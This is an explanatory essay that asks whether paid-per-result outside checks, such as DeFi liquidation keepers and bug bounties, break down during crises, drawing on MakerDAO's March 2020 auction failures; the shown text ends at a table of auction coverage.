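# Do Bounty-Driven Third-Party Safety Checks Fail When Stress Is Highest?

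## What a bounty-driven check is and what the claim says

A bounty-driven check is a safety check by outsiders who are paid only for accepted results and have no duty to take part. Software companies use such checks to find security flaws, and crypto lending systems use them to close loans that have become unsafe. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) lists Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies that have recently opened bounty programmes with AI safety in mind. The claim is that these checks fail when stress is highest. Critics worry that people who check for money may stay away once the work becomes costly or risky, and a crisis can make it so for every checker on the same day.

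The owner of a liquidation bot earns a bonus for each bad loan the bot closes, while an inspector earns a salary. On a quiet day, the owner earns nothing and the inspector is still paid. On a terrible day, the owner may earn a great deal but is also free to switch the bot off, whereas an inspector who stays home is in breach of contract.

### The definition and some cases that strain it

The definition rests on how the checker earns money, on who may take part, and on what the checker owes.

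Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties for others, calls them a "pay-for-results" approach in its *Bug Bounty Program (BBP)*. Checkers who find nothing earn nothing, however long they search. Somebody other than the checker also usually decides whether a result is accepted. Wang and colleagues report that most submissions at Google lead to no bug in any product.

Anyone who follows the rules may take part. Google paid 632 researchers from 68 countries in 2023. On a lending protocol, any user may close an unsafe loan, though *Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* (2026) describes the work as a specialised trade that advanced bots dominate. A check can therefore be open to everyone and still have few participants. In *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2021) counted 2,011 addresses behind 28,138 loan closures up to April 2021, with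 one address making 2,482 of them.

Finally, nobody has to come. Google has no contract, explicit or implicit, for a bug hunter's time.

A retained checker is also an outsider, but is paid to be available and must act when called, whatever turns up. An in-house team has the same duty, but its members are employees. Unpaid volunteers, like bounty hunters, have no duty to check, but price changes don't directly affect whether volunteers take part. Programmes that offer only public thanks count as volunteer programmes.

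Some arrangements are harder to classify. A red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to expose its weaknesses) on a day rate earns the same however many flaws they find, so the arrangement is not a bounty. Whether it is a retainer depends on the contract. Fast Company Middle East described OpenAI's call for contract red-teamers whom the company could summon as needed. If they may decline, OpenAI pays for the time they work but has no guarantee that they will come when called, so they are neither bounty hunters nor retained checkers.

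A contest with a fixed prize pool counts as bounty-driven if anyone may enter and only accepted findings win. Unlike a bounty paid per fault, the pool does not grow with the number of faults, so each extra entrant lowers what the others can expect to win. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has proposed open contests for AI systems with subjective prize criteria, which make entrants less certain what the judges will like. An invitation-only contest also pays only for accepted findings, but it drops open entry. It still shares the weakness that critics have in mind, because invited people can also stay away.

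A monitoring service that bills per call is not a bounty-driven check, because it earns a fee for every case it examines, including the harmless ones, and normally has to answer each call. It may run out of capacity in a crisis, but it has no incentive to examine fewer cases.

### How a crypto loan ends in liquidation

Most of the hard evidence comes from decentralised finance, or DeFi, where smart contracts (programs on a blockchain) take the place of a bank. Because borrowers are anonymous, they must protect lenders by locking collateral into the contract, in the form of crypto assets worth more than the loan. The contract values this collateral using market prices supplied by a service called an oracle. Liquidation is the forced sale of the collateral once it no longer safely covers the debt. The outside operator who triggers the sale or buys the collateral, nearly always through a bot,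 is called a keeper or liquidator.

The contract decides whether a loan is safe by computing a health factor:

health factor = (collateral value × liquidation threshold) ÷ debt

Anyone may liquidate a loan when its health factor is below 1. In an example from Qin and colleagues, a borrower deposits 3 ETH, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, as collateral. At 3,500 dollars each, the deposit is worth 10,500 dollars. With a threshold of 0.8, the borrower can owe up to 8,400 dollars, and borrows all of it. ETH then falls to 3,300 dollars, so the collateral is worth 9,900 dollars. The health factor is 0.8 of that, 7,920 dollars, divided by the debt of 8,400 dollars, or about 0.94. A keeper repays half the debt, 4,200 dollars, and in return may take 1.4 ETH at a discounted price of 3,000 dollars each. That ETH has a market value of 4,620 dollars, so the keeper makes a profit of 420 dollars.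 The borrower keeps 1.6 ETH against a debt of 4,200 dollars, and the health factor is back just above 1.

Suppose no keeper liquidates the loan. Once ETH falls below 3,080 dollars, the collateral no longer covers the debt plus the keeper's 10 percent bonus. At 2,800 dollars, a 15 percent drop from 3,300, the collateral is worth exactly as much as the debt. Any further fall leaves bad debt, the part of the loan still unpaid after the collateral is sold. ETH lost 43 percent in the crash of March 2020.

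The 420 dollars is also before costs. Every Ethereum transaction carries a fee that depends on the gas price (the price per unit of computation), which rises when many users compete for space. Aave, the largest DeFi lender, advises developers to liquidate only when the bonus exceeds the gas costs. This is the participation condition, under which a checker acts only if the expected reward exceeds the expected cost. With a 10 percent bonus and a fee of 100 dollars, a liquidator who repays less than 1,000 dollars of debt loses money. Qin and colleagues found that, on one day in April 2021, 350 loans on the lending protocol Compound were open to liquidation but unprofitable to liquidate at that fee.

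The keeper may not need its own capital. A flash loan, which must be taken out and repaid within one transaction, can supply the 4,200 dollars if the whole liquidation fits into that transaction. In 2020, liquidations did not fit into one transaction at MakerDAO, the protocol behind the dollar-pegged token Dai, because it sold collateral by auction. Any user could start an auction, and the opening bid could be any amount. Keepers raised their bids in Dai for the whole lot until one covered the debt, then competed by accepting less collateral. An auction could run for hours, so the price could move against the winner. Keepers lost money on 641 of the 6,762 MakerDAO liquidations that Qin and colleagues studied. *The Auctions of the Maker Protocol* describes MakerDAO's plan for covering the loss if "no one wants to buy the collateral", first from surplus fees and then by selling newly issued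 tokens.

These systems operate at a large scale. Aave Labs' *Aave V4's New Liquidation Engine* reports nearly 295,000 liquidations on Aave since launch, worth more than 3.3 billion dollars in total.

### How a bug bounty works

In a bug bounty, a company publishes a list of systems that outsiders may probe and a table of rewards, with larger sums for more dangerous flaws. A researcher, or hunter, who finds a flaw submits a report with steps to reproduce it. Reviewers then triage the reports, sorting them into real, duplicate, minor and false. They reject reports that are invalid, out of scope or negligible in impact, without paying the hunter.

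HackerOne is one of the main platforms, and its own staff often do the first sorting of reports. Its *Post-Submission Guide* gives provisional times: two to four business days for validation, another four to ten days for the company's own review, and payment about two weeks after submission. It gives no typical time for the fix. *BountyBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests AI agents on real bounties, describes a slower process, in which the company and the hunter may exchange messages for weeks or months before they agree on how to assess the report.

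GitLab's *HackerOne Process* describes the procedure in unusual detail. HackerOne's team first validates a report. A GitLab engineer on rotation then reviews that validation, scores the severity, checks for duplicates and passes the flaw to the developers responsible for the feature. For flaws of medium severity and above, GitLab pays part of the bounty at triage. After 30 days it may pay an approved award even if nobody has confirmed a fix. A hunter can therefore be paid while the flaw is still open, so figures on bounties paid are a poor guide to how many flaws a company has fixed.

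Reviewers also have some discretion over which reports they accept. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Reviewers' Lens*, compared pairs of closely similar reports with different outcomes and found that hunters with higher reputations fared better. A newcomer deciding whether to spend a month on a search has to discount the posted reward for this disadvantage as well.

### Detecting, verifying and acting

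Any check requires someone to detect the problem, someone or something to verify that it is real, and someone to act on it. Crypto lending and bug bounties give these jobs to different parties.

| Job | Crypto loan | Bug bounty |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | A keeper's bot watches prices and loans | A hunter finds a flaw and reports it |
| Verifying | The smart contract recomputes the health factor from the oracle's price | Platform staff and company engineers reproduce the flaw |
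| Acting | The keeper repays debt and takes collateral | The company's developers write and release a fix |
| What earns the bounty | Completed action | An accepted report |

The keeper's bounty covers both finding the problem and fixing it, and verification takes a fraction of a second. The keeper gets paid as long as the oracle's price is right and the transaction gets through. The hunter's bounty covers only detection, except in programmes that also pay outsiders for a patch. Salaried staff, who have a queue to work through, do the rest.

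If hunters keep sending good reports in a crisis and the reviewers cannot read them, the check as a whole has failed, but its bounty-driven part has worked. The failure is in the review, so the backlog does not prove that paid outsiders stop taking part.

### Stress and coverage

Stress is a sharp rise in the number of cases that need a check. In lending, most of the work happens during stress. *DeFi Lending* (Chiu and Danisman, 2026) found that the ten largest waves of liquidations made up roughly 80 percent of the value liquidated on Aave's third version on Ethereum between January 2023 and May 2025.

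Correlated stress is a narrower term for a shock that raises the need for checks and hampers many checkers at the same time. If a single minor token crashes while the network is quiet, keepers have more work but can do it without obstruction. If ETH crashes, hundreds of loans fail while frightened traders congest the blockchain that keepers have to use. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the global financial system, warns that congestion on a blockchain can disrupt the DeFi services that run on it. Congestion can also increase the need for checks. In January 2022, bots overloaded the Solana blockchain, borrowers could not top up their collateral, and forced liquidations followed. In finance, wrong-way risk is the risk that protection weakens in the same conditions that make it necessary. The critics claim that this risk is built into bounty-driven checks.

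Coverage is the share of cases needing a check that get a good enough one in time. For a loan, "in time" means before the collateral is worth less than the debt. For a software flaw, it means before an attacker uses it. A check that is completed but protects nobody is not good enough. This excludes the MakerDAO liquidations of March 2020 in which keepers won collateral at auction for almost nothing.

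Activity can rise while coverage falls. For example, liquidations might rise tenfold in a crash while the number of unsafe loans rises twentyfold. An analyst can calculate coverage for loans because the blockchain records every position, including unsafe loans that nobody liquidated. For software, nobody knows the total number of flaws, so bug bounty data can show whether hunters take part and how quickly reviewers respond, but it provides only weak evidence of coverage.

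### Three strengths of the claim

"Bounty-driven checks fail under stress" can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The decline claim is that coverage falls under stress. Evidence for it has to compare the same system in calm and in crisis, and show that during the crisis either a smaller share of unsafe loans was closed in time or bad debt grew faster than the volume of loans at risk. Steady coverage through several episodes of correlated stress would refute the claim, but episodes of plain stress would not be enough, because a busy day on an uncongested network doesn't test keepers in the way critics describe. The claim is also rather weak, since hospitals, fire brigades and bank call centres probably lose coverage in a disaster too.

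The comparative claim is that coverage falls further than it would under another arrangement, such as a retained checker or an in-house team. This is the claim that matters to someone choosing how to protect a system. Suppose that a shock cuts keepers' coverage from 95 percent to 80, and that the same shock would have cut a salaried team's from 90 to 60. The decline claim is then true, but the comparative claim is false. Testing the comparative claim requires comparing two arrangements under the same shock, or studying one system that switched arrangements and met similar shocks before and after. A drop in keepers' coverage is not enough evidence by itself, because a salaried operator's transactions would have waited in the same congested queue, and some of what looks like desertion may be an obstacle that would have stopped anyone.

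The collapse claim is that coverage fails almost entirely at the peak. Any threshold for "almost entirely" is somewhat arbitrary, but it should be set before anyone looks at the records. One half is a lenient choice, since it counts as a collapse any episode in which most cases that need a check in the worst hours go without one. Testing the claim requires hourly or finer data, because a daily figure can hide a collapse. If keepers stop working for two hours in which 30 percent of the day's unsafe loans come due, and handle all the others, daily coverage is still 70 percent. One documented collapse proves that collapse is possible, but the critics' general claim that such checks vanish in a crisis is true only if most severe episodes look that way. A run of severe episodes in which coverage stayed above the threshold would refute it. The collapse claim can also be true while the comparative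 claim is false, if a crisis is bad enough to stop the salaried inspectors too.

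## The argument that paid outsiders stay away in a crisis, premise by premise

The critics' argument has five premises:

1. A checker acts only if the chance of payment times the reward exceeds the costs, including the cost of tied-up capital.
2. Stress raises those costs and lowers the chance of payment.
3. It does so for all checkers together.
4. The need for checks rises at the same time.
5. Nobody has a duty to step in.

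The five premises, as stated, don't support the critics' conclusion that coverage falls when stress is highest. Suppose a crash triples a keeper's costs and halves the chance of payment, but multiplies the reward by ten. All five premises are true, yet the expected reward has risen fivefold and the costs only threefold, so the keeper has more reason to act than before. For the conclusion to follow, premise 2 has to mean that stress lowers the expected reward net of costs, and most of the disagreement is about whether it does. Even then, the argument supports only the decline claim. The collapse claim also depends on how large the effects are, and the comparative claim depends on how salaried staff would have done in the same crisis.

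### Premise 1: a checker acts only if the job pays

This is the participation condition. On a protocol with a fixed bonus, if the transaction fee is the only cost, it means that the smallest amount of debt worth repaying is

break-even loan = fee ÷ (chance of payment × bonus rate)

Suppose the bonus is 5 percent, a liquidation uses 400,000 units of gas, ETH trades at 2,000 dollars, and the keeper is certain to be paid. At a gas price of 30 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of an ETH), the fee is 0.012 ETH, or 24 dollars, and the keeper breaks even on a loan of 480 dollars. At 1,000 gwei, the fee is 800 dollars, and the keeper loses money on any loan below 16,000 dollars.

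Keepers therefore drop small loans first. At 1,000 gwei, liquidating a 10,000-dollar loan earns 500 dollars and costs 800 in fees, while liquidating a million-dollar loan earns 50,000 dollars for the same fee. The number of loans covered could therefore fall steeply with little change in the dollar value covered. The 350 unprofitable loans that Qin and colleagues found on Compound in April 2021 had 125,722 dollars of collateral in total, about 360 dollars each. Compound held more than ten billion dollars at the time, so thousands of such loans could go bad without endangering it.

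A bot's chance of being paid matters as much as the fee. If two equally fast bots go after the same loan and the loser still pays the fee, each has a one-in-two chance of being paid, and the break-even loan at 1,000 gwei doubles to $32,000.

A high fee drives keepers away from small loans, but a high cost of capital can drive them away from loans of every size, because it grows with the loan. Suppose tying up the money costs a keeper 2 percent of the loan, counting interest and the risk that the price drops before the keeper can sell. If the keeper is certain to be paid, the break-even loan at 1,000 gwei is then 800 ÷ (0.05 − 0.02), or about 26,700 dollars. If the cost of capital reaches 5 percent, no loan is worth taking.

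A fair objection is that some people liquidate for reasons other than the bonus. Someone who has lent a large sum through the protocol shares in any bad debt, and may accept a small loss on a liquidation to avoid a larger one. This objection comes up again under premise 5.

Keepers can also fail to act when the job pays. *Liquidations* (Perez, Werner and colleagues, 2020) describes a Compound account with more than 3 million dollars of ETH that was open to liquidation for a single block in 2019. A keeper could have made 150,000 dollars in one transaction, but nobody did. This is consistent with premise 1, which gives only a necessary condition for acting. But it means that keepers don't always stay away because they have calculated that the job won't pay. The bot may have been slow or broken, and a larger bonus would not have fixed that.

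### Premise 2: stress makes the job pay less

Besides the fee, a crash raises slippage, the gap between the oracle's price and the price at which a keeper can actually sell the collateral. Slippage widens when many keepers sell into the same thin market. Zbandut and Goldstein (2026), in *Vault as a credit instrument*, combine the two costs to find the smallest bonus at which a liquidation pays. A keeper who repays one dollar of debt receives collateral worth 1 + bonus at the oracle's price, and sells it for a fraction 1 − *s* of that, where *s* is the slippage. Let *c* be the fee per dollar of debt, including any extra payment to get ahead of rivals in the queue. The keeper breaks even when (1 + bonus) × (1 − *s*) − 1 = *c*, so

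smallest bonus = (*c* + *s*) ÷ (1 − *s*)

On the calm day, with a 24-dollar fee and 2 percent slippage, the keeper needs a bonus of 2.3 percent on a 10,000-dollar loan. In the crash, with an 800-dollar fee and 6 percent slippage, the same loan needs a bonus of 14.9 percent, and a million-dollar loan needs 6.5 percent. A 5 percent bonus, more than twice what the keeper needs for the smaller loan on the calm day, is too small for either loan in the crash. Once slippage passes about 4.8 percent, that bonus is too small for a loan of any size, even without a fee.

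Zbandut and Goldstein then turn this into a proposition about congestion. They call a liquidation viable if the expected profit before fees at least covers the gas and the cost of priority. Wrong-way risk is present when

Pr(not viable | the loan needs liquidating) > Pr(not viable)

Liquidation is more likely to lose money when a loan needs it than it is in general. For example, liquidating a loan might be unprofitable in 1 percent of all hours but in 20 percent of the hours when its health factor is below 1. An analyst who used the 1 percent figure would badly underestimate the lenders' risk.

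The proposition states a condition, and whether a given protocol meets it has to be tested with data. The condition is easy to meet, because a rise from 1 percent to 2 percent would count as wrong-way risk without being a collapse. Zbandut and Goldstein suggest measuring viability by the share of unsafe loans that keepers close within a set time. They add that viability falls as gas prices become more closely tied to market stress, but their proof relies on an assumption about how the two move together, and they note that this link could change if congestion on the blockchain changes.

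The Basel Committee's *Counterparty credit risk definitions and terminology* (2019), part of the international rules for banks, distinguishes two kinds of wrong-way risk. The risk is general when a bank's trading partners are more likely to default if markets as a whole do badly. It is specific when the bank's exposure to one partner grows along with that partner's chance of default because of the nature of their trades. Keepers can bring both kinds. Congestion after a market crash hampers keepers in general, while a keeper whose savings are in the same token as the borrowers' collateral has a more specific problem, because the fall in price that makes the loans unsafe also shrinks the money it has to liquidate them.

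### The objection that crises also raise rewards

One objection to premise 2 is that keepers profit most during a crash. MakerDAO's keepers made $13.13 million in March 2020, far above their usual monthly profit. A crisis could raise rewards in several ways, not all of which help coverage.

More loans fail in a crash, including larger ones, so building and running a liquidation bot becomes more worthwhile. But the extra volume doesn't make an unprofitable liquidation profitable. If a liquidation costs a keeper 800 dollars and pays 500, doing a thousand more like it doesn't help.

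In an auction, the reward has no fixed limit. When bidders leave, those who remain can buy the collateral more cheaply, which should tempt others back. But the lenders pay for the lower price, and a sale at close to zero adds almost nothing to coverage.

The gas price partly reflects how eager keepers are to liquidate. Qin and colleagues found that 74 percent of fixed-bonus liquidations paid an above-average fee, which suggests that keepers were outbidding one another. No sensible keeper bids more than the liquidation is worth, so competition among keepers cannot price all of them out. Only other blockchain users, such as traders rushing to sell, can do that. We therefore cannot tell whether a gas price of 1,000 gwei is driving keepers away unless we know who is paying it.

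The keepers' speed is perhaps better evidence against the critics. On Compound up to September 2020, Perez and colleagues found that keepers took about 60 percent of liquidated collateral in the same block it became available, 85 percent within two blocks (around half a minute) and 95 percent within 16. Most of this collateral was liquidated on a few turbulent days, so the figures largely describe keepers under stress. But they leave out loans that nobody ever liquidated, which are the ones critics worry about.

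A protocol could also raise the bonus. Zbandut and Goldstein show that a large enough bonus makes any liquidation viable as long as costs stay finite. But a larger bonus gives the keeper more collateral to sell for each dollar of debt, which pushes the price down further and leaves less for the lenders. The increase may also come too late, because many protocols delay rule changes by 24 to 72 hours to guard against hostile takeovers, while a crash may leave only hours in which a change would help.

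### Why money can leave when rewards are highest

Economists had a version of this dispute long before DeFi. Arbitrageurs profit by buying something for less than it is worth, which pushes its price back towards its proper value. Keepers do something similar when they buy collateral at a discount. In most earlier models, arbitrageurs bought more aggressively the further a price fell. Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Limits of Arbitrage*, argued that they may instead buy less aggressively, because they mostly invest other people's money.

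In their model, an asset is worth 1 dollar, and everyone will know this at the end. Until then, pessimistic traders push the price down. The arbitrageurs know the true value, but their investors don't understand the strategy and judge it by recent results. If the arbitrageurs lose money, the investors withdraw some of what is left. The parameter *a* measures how strongly the investors react. For every 1 percent that the arbitrageurs lose, the money they manage shrinks by *a* percent.

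Shleifer and Vishny give a numerical example in which "[a]rbitrageurs bail out of the market when opportunities are the best." In it, *a* = 1.2 and arbitrageurs start with 20 cents for each unit of the asset. They spend it all when the price is 90 cents, expecting a gain of 11 percent. Pessimism then deepens, and the price falls to 76 cents. The arbitrageurs lose 15 percent, and withdrawals bring the total drop in their funds to 18 percent, leaving 16.4 cents. A purchase at this point would gain 31 percent, nearly three times as much as before, but they have less money to buy with.

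"Bail out" is a strong phrase for what happens in the example, where the arbitrageurs cut their holdings by less than 4 percent, from 0.222 units to 0.214. The price falls to 76 cents, and it would have fallen to 80 if they could have replaced their losses. They would leave the market completely only if *a* exceeded 4.5, which means a 10 percent loss would cost them more than 45 percent of their funds. The model therefore supports the decline claim fairly directly, but it supports the collapse claim only if investors are extremely nervous.

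The arbitrageurs retreat most after a shock they thought unlikely. If the chance of a further fall is above 35 percent, they keep some cash in reserve, and above 39 percent they buy more during the fall.

Shleifer and Vishny consider the objections that investors may be slow to withdraw and that an arbitrageur with varied holdings won't lose on all of them at once. They reply that creditors often demand repayment before investors withdraw, and that arbitrageurs may sell early because they fear withdrawals. They also concede that traders whose funding does not depend on recent results could undo the effect if there were enough of them. They doubt there would be enough after a very large shock, when most specialists have already committed their money and outsiders lack the experience to replace them.

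The theory applies less well to keepers who use flash loans, because they have no investors to lose. Slippage still matters to them, since they have to sell the collateral at once to repay the flash loan. Qin and colleagues counted only 623 flash loans used for liquidations, about one for every 45 liquidations. These averaged about 777,000 dollars each, so keepers seem to have used them mainly to liquidate large loans. The theory fits MakerDAO's 2020 auctions much better, because bidders had to commit money for hours.

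### Premise 3: the same shock keeps everyone away

Having many checkers is good protection if they are absent at different times. Suppose there are four, each absent 10 percent of the time in calm conditions and 80 percent of the time during shocks, which take up 2 percent of the time. If their absences are independent within each condition, all four are absent 0.01 percent of the time in calm conditions and 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴) during shocks.

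| | All four absent |
|---|---|
| In a shock | 41% |
| In calm conditions | 0.01% |
| Overall | 0.83% (about 73 hours a year) |
| Overall, if absences were independent at the same average rate | 0.017% (about 90 minutes a year) |

Each checker is absent 11.4 percent of the time on average. An analyst who knew only this average and assumed that checkers are absent independently of one another would underestimate the time with no checker present by a factor of about 49. Nearly 99 percent of the time with no checker falls within shocks, when a missing check does the most damage.

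Adding more checkers of the same kind reduces the risk slowly. It takes 21 of them to bring the chance that all are absent in a shock below 1 percent, whereas a calculation using the average figure gives three. Variety helps much more. If one of the original four is immune to shocks, and so is absent 10 percent of the time whatever happens, the chance that all four are absent in a shock drops from 41 percent to 5 percent. Matching that with ordinary checkers would take 14 of them.

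So the dispute over premise 3 is about how much checkers have in common. They may share a blockchain, bot software or a source of money. Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2009), in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, explain how shared funding can make traders pull back together. Traders who borrow to buy an asset have to pay part of the price, called the margin, themselves. In October 1987, the margin on one futures contract rose from 5,000 dollars to 15,000. A trader with 150,000 dollars could hold 30 contracts before the increase but only 10 after it, even without having lost any money.

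Two spirals can follow. If lenders raise margins when markets become hard to trade in, traders cut their positions. This makes the markets even harder to trade in, and lenders raise margins again. If traders already own the falling asset, their sales lower its price, and the new losses force them to sell more. Brunnermeier and Pedersen conclude that a larger surge in demand to trade can leave fewer traders willing to meet it. Because traders use one pool of capital for many assets, a shock to their funding affects all of those assets.

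The same model gives good reason for doubt, because small changes in funding have no effect on the market while traders have ample capital. Margins can even fall in a crisis if lenders know that the low price is temporary, because buying far below an asset's true value provides a cushion against further falls. The spiral starts when lenders cannot tell a passing panic from bad news. Past a certain point, a small further loss can then cause a sudden drop in trading. This is the closest the theory comes to the collapse that critics describe, and it suggests that keepers could look reliable through several moderate crashes and still fail in a slightly larger one.

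The critics' argument also works only if each case has few checkers, since one is enough to close a loan. The average MakerDAO auction in the records of Qin and colleagues had only 1.99 bidders. That figure is a lower limit on the number of keepers available, because others may have been watching and decided that the price was already too high for them.

### Premise 4: the need for checks rises at the same time

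This is almost necessarily true of crypto loans, because a fall in a token's price affects every loan that uses it as collateral. Perez and colleagues estimated that from July 2020, about $350 million to $600 million of collateral on Compound was within a 5 percent price move of liquidation. A 3 percent move in the dollar-pegged token Dai alone would have exposed more than $10 million to liquidation.

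Borrowers add to the effect by looping, which means depositing a token, borrowing against it, buying more of the token and depositing that too. Somebody who can borrow 80 cents against each dollar of collateral can turn 1 dollar into as much as 5 dollars of collateral, since 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5, and all the loans in the loop become unsafe together. Perez and colleagues found 2,141 accounts doing this on Compound, with over 600 million dollars, about half of all deposits. Liquidations can also lead to more liquidations, because keepers who sell the collateral push down its price and make more loans unsafe.

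However, the need for keepers can rise without congestion. Perez and colleagues point out three large bursts of liquidations in 2020. Two followed falls in ETH, but the one on 29 July came from Dai drifting away from its peg. A problem with one token can create a lot of work for keepers without making every trader on the network panic. Keepers then have more liquidations to perform at ordinary costs, which is good for coverage.

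The premise is also much weaker outside lending. A fault in a program exists on quiet days too. A crisis does not usually create hundreds of new faults, but it may increase the number of attackers looking for them or the damage they could do.

### Premise 5: nobody has a duty to step in

This is true by definition. The open question is whether someone else will act anyway.

Large lenders have a motive to close risky loans even at a loss. Suppose that closing a 10,000-dollar loan at 1,000 gwei loses 300 dollars, and leaving it open would create 2,000 dollars of bad debt. A lender with 1 percent of the pool would save only 20 dollars by closing the loan, so it has no reason to act. A lender with 27.4 percent, the share one account supplied on Compound in the data of Perez and colleagues, would save about 550 dollars and should act. The top ten accounts supplied 49 percent. But a large lender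 can help only if it has a working bot ready before the crash, and the largest one on Compound also owed 247 million dollars.

A retained checker with a duty to act will still be tempted to stay away if the penalty is smaller than the loss from acting, for example if acting would lose them 30,000 dollars and staying away would lose them 10,000. The same is true of market makers, the firms that some exchanges require to keep offering to buy and sell. A duty also doesn't help get a transaction through a congested network. Premise 5 therefore explains why bounty-driven checks have no guaranteed minimum, but not how much better a retained checker would do.

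### What each premise predicts

Because a blockchain records fees, bids and unsafe loans, most of this is testable.

| Premise | What the records should show if it holds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Checkers act only if it pays | Loans left open are mostly below the break-even size at that hour's gas price | Keepers regularly close loans at an expected loss |
| 2. Stress lowers the net reward | The share of unsafe loans worth liquidating falls as fees and slippage rise | Rewards keep pace with costs, and as many keepers compete as before |
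| 3. It affects all checkers together | Most keepers go quiet in the same hours | Some keepers carry on as usual, or newcomers replace those who leave |
| 4. Need rises at the same time | Unsafe loans peak in the hours when the network is most congested | Many of the peaks come when the network is quiet |
| 5. Nobody has a duty to step in | Loans that keepers abandon stay open until the price recovers or the debt goes bad | Lenders or protocol staff close them promptly |

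High profits for keepers in a crash could support either side, so profit figures are of little use without a count of the bidders. If many keepers bid and each earns more than usual, crises do raise rewards enough to bring people in. If profits are high because only one or two keepers bid, they reflect how many stayed away.

Large, profitable loans that stay open for hours would be a problem for both sides of the argument. Coverage would have fallen, as critics expect, even though the work was still profitable. Broken bots and blocked transactions would be more likely causes than a lack of profit.

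## 12 March 2020: the day MakerDAO's keepers did not bid

MakerDAO's keepers failed on 12 and 13 March 2020, during the crypto crash known as Black Thursday. In each of more than 1,400 auctions, a keeper bought up to 50 ETH for a tiny fraction of a cent because no rival bid arrived. Liquidating loans paid extremely well that day, so a lack of profit can't fully explain the failure.

### From the price fall to the auctions

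As fear about Covid-19 spread through financial markets, ETH fell from 195 dollars to 136 in about twelve hours and reached a low of 96 dollars the next day, according to DeFi Saver, a service that manages MakerDAO loans for borrowers. Traders rushed to move and sell their coins, and submitted more transactions than Ethereum could process. Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* reports an average gas price of almost 200 gwei in the worst hour of 12 March and over 400 the next day.

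MakerDAO's oracle took the median price from a set of approved sources and held it for an hour before the protocol used it, to give borrowers time to react. On 12 March, the updates got stuck in the same queue as everyone else's transactions. Around noon, according to DeFi Saver, the next price due to take effect was 166 dollars, while most exchanges were already trading below 140. No new update arrived for two hours. The next one was 136.75 dollars, due to take effect an hour later.

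The delay helped some borrowers, who used the time to add collateral, but it also turned a gradual fall in the oracle price into a single drop. Keepers could liquidate an ether loan once its collateral was worth less than 150 percent of the debt. When the oracle price went from 166 dollars to 136.75, a loan at 170 percent fell straight to 140 percent. DeFi Saver's software repaid debt automatically when a loan neared the limit, but it could not act in time. The company found that the drop would push 80 of its 280 loans below 150 percent, and its staff repaid some of the debt by hand.

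For keepers, the step meant that loans that would have failed over several hours failed together. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) counts 4,447 auctions from around 1,200 loans. There were more auctions than loans because the protocol sold collateral in lots of up to 50 ETH. CoinDesk's *For DeFi's Sake, Maker Should Take Blame for Black Thursday Losses* reports that the biggest borrower lost 35,000 ETH. At 50 ETH each, that would have filled 700 lots.

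MakerDAO's members had a call scheduled for that day. *Episode 77* (2020), MakerDAO's summary of the call, includes a report that one keeper was bidding close to zero at a gas price of 300 gwei and that nobody was bidding against it. Members discussed shutting the protocol down. They could not change the auction rules for 24 hours because the protocol had a built-in delay on rule changes.

### Why an auction tied up keepers' money

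Suppose a lot contains 50 ETH at 136 dollars each, worth 6,800 dollars in total. If the loan is exactly at the 150 percent limit, the debt is 4,533 Dai. MakerDAO added a 13 percent penalty, so the auction had to raise 5,123 Dai. Keepers bid up to that amount in the first phase, then competed in the second by accepting less ETH for that amount. With plenty of competition, the winner would get slightly more than 37.7 ETH, which is worth 5,123 dollars, and the borrower would get about 12 ETH back. The auction closed when ten minutes passed without a better bid.

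Keepers had to pay when they bid. The contract held the leading bidder's Dai and returned it only if somebody else bid higher. The winner received ETH and had to sell it for Dai before bidding with that money again. A keeper with 50,000 Dai could therefore lead only nine full-lot auctions at a time, or handle 18 an hour if winning and reselling a lot took half an hour. *Quantitative Analysis of MakerDAO's Liquidation System* (Kjäer, 2021) found that almost 800 auctions ended in the busiest hour of 12 March. Covering 800 full lots at once would have taken about 4.1 million Dai.

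Dai was also hard to find. Borrowers were buying it to repay their loans before keepers could liquidate them, and each purchase made the next one more expensive. *While Stability Lasts* (2020) compares this to a short squeeze, in which traders who have to buy back an asset drive up its price. *(In)Stability for the Blockchain* (2019), in a passage added after the crash, puts the premium these borrowers paid at about 10 percent.

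These costs were still small relative to the lot's value. At a 10 percent premium, 5,123 Dai cost 5,635 dollars, and the lot was worth 6,800. At 450 gwei, a transaction using 400,000 units of gas cost about 24 dollars. The bigger risk was that ETH would fall further before the keeper could sell. CoinDesk gives the example of buyers who paid 170 Dai per ETH and sold at 130 two hours later, a loss of 24 percent.

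### What the four keepers did

According to MakerDAO, about four keepers were active, each with one or more bots. The Maker Foundation, the non-profit organisation that supported the protocol, ran one of the four. Its bot had technical problems, which congestion made worse, and could not bid for several hours. Another keeper ran out of Dai and could not bid until it had found more, also several hours later. The other two submitted zero bids. (The bids were not exactly zero. Most were for one wei, the smallest possible amount, which is a billionth of a billionth of a Dai.)

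None of the four matches the critics' picture of a checker who stops because the work doesn't pay. The keepers MakerDAO describes either wanted to bid and couldn't, or bid almost nothing because such low bids could win. But CoinDesk reports that some keepers stayed out because ETH was falling too fast, and MakerDAO's list would omit them because it covers only active keepers.

The Foundation's bot is also relevant to the claim that bounty-driven checks lose more coverage than other arrangements would. It was the closest thing MakerDAO had to an in-house checker, since the Foundation wanted the protocol to survive whether or not the bot made money. It still failed for hours, but one bot is not enough to judge retained checkers by.

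### Triggering slowed, bidding failed

Kjäer's thesis, written at the Technical University of Vienna, separates two jobs that keepers did at MakerDAO. They triggered auctions by sending transactions that reported unsafe loans, and they bid in those auctions. Kjäer collected the Ethereum records of every ether-backed loan from 18 November 2019 to 17 November 2020. An auction counted as covering its debt if it reached the second phase, because keepers could bid in that phase only after somebody had offered the full debt and penalty.

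| Period | Auctions | Covered the debt |
|---|---|---|
| Before 12 March | 626 | 96.8% |
| 12–13 March | 4,094 | 29.6% |
| 14–16 March | 102 | 61.8% |
| 17 March to 17 November | 356 | 100% |

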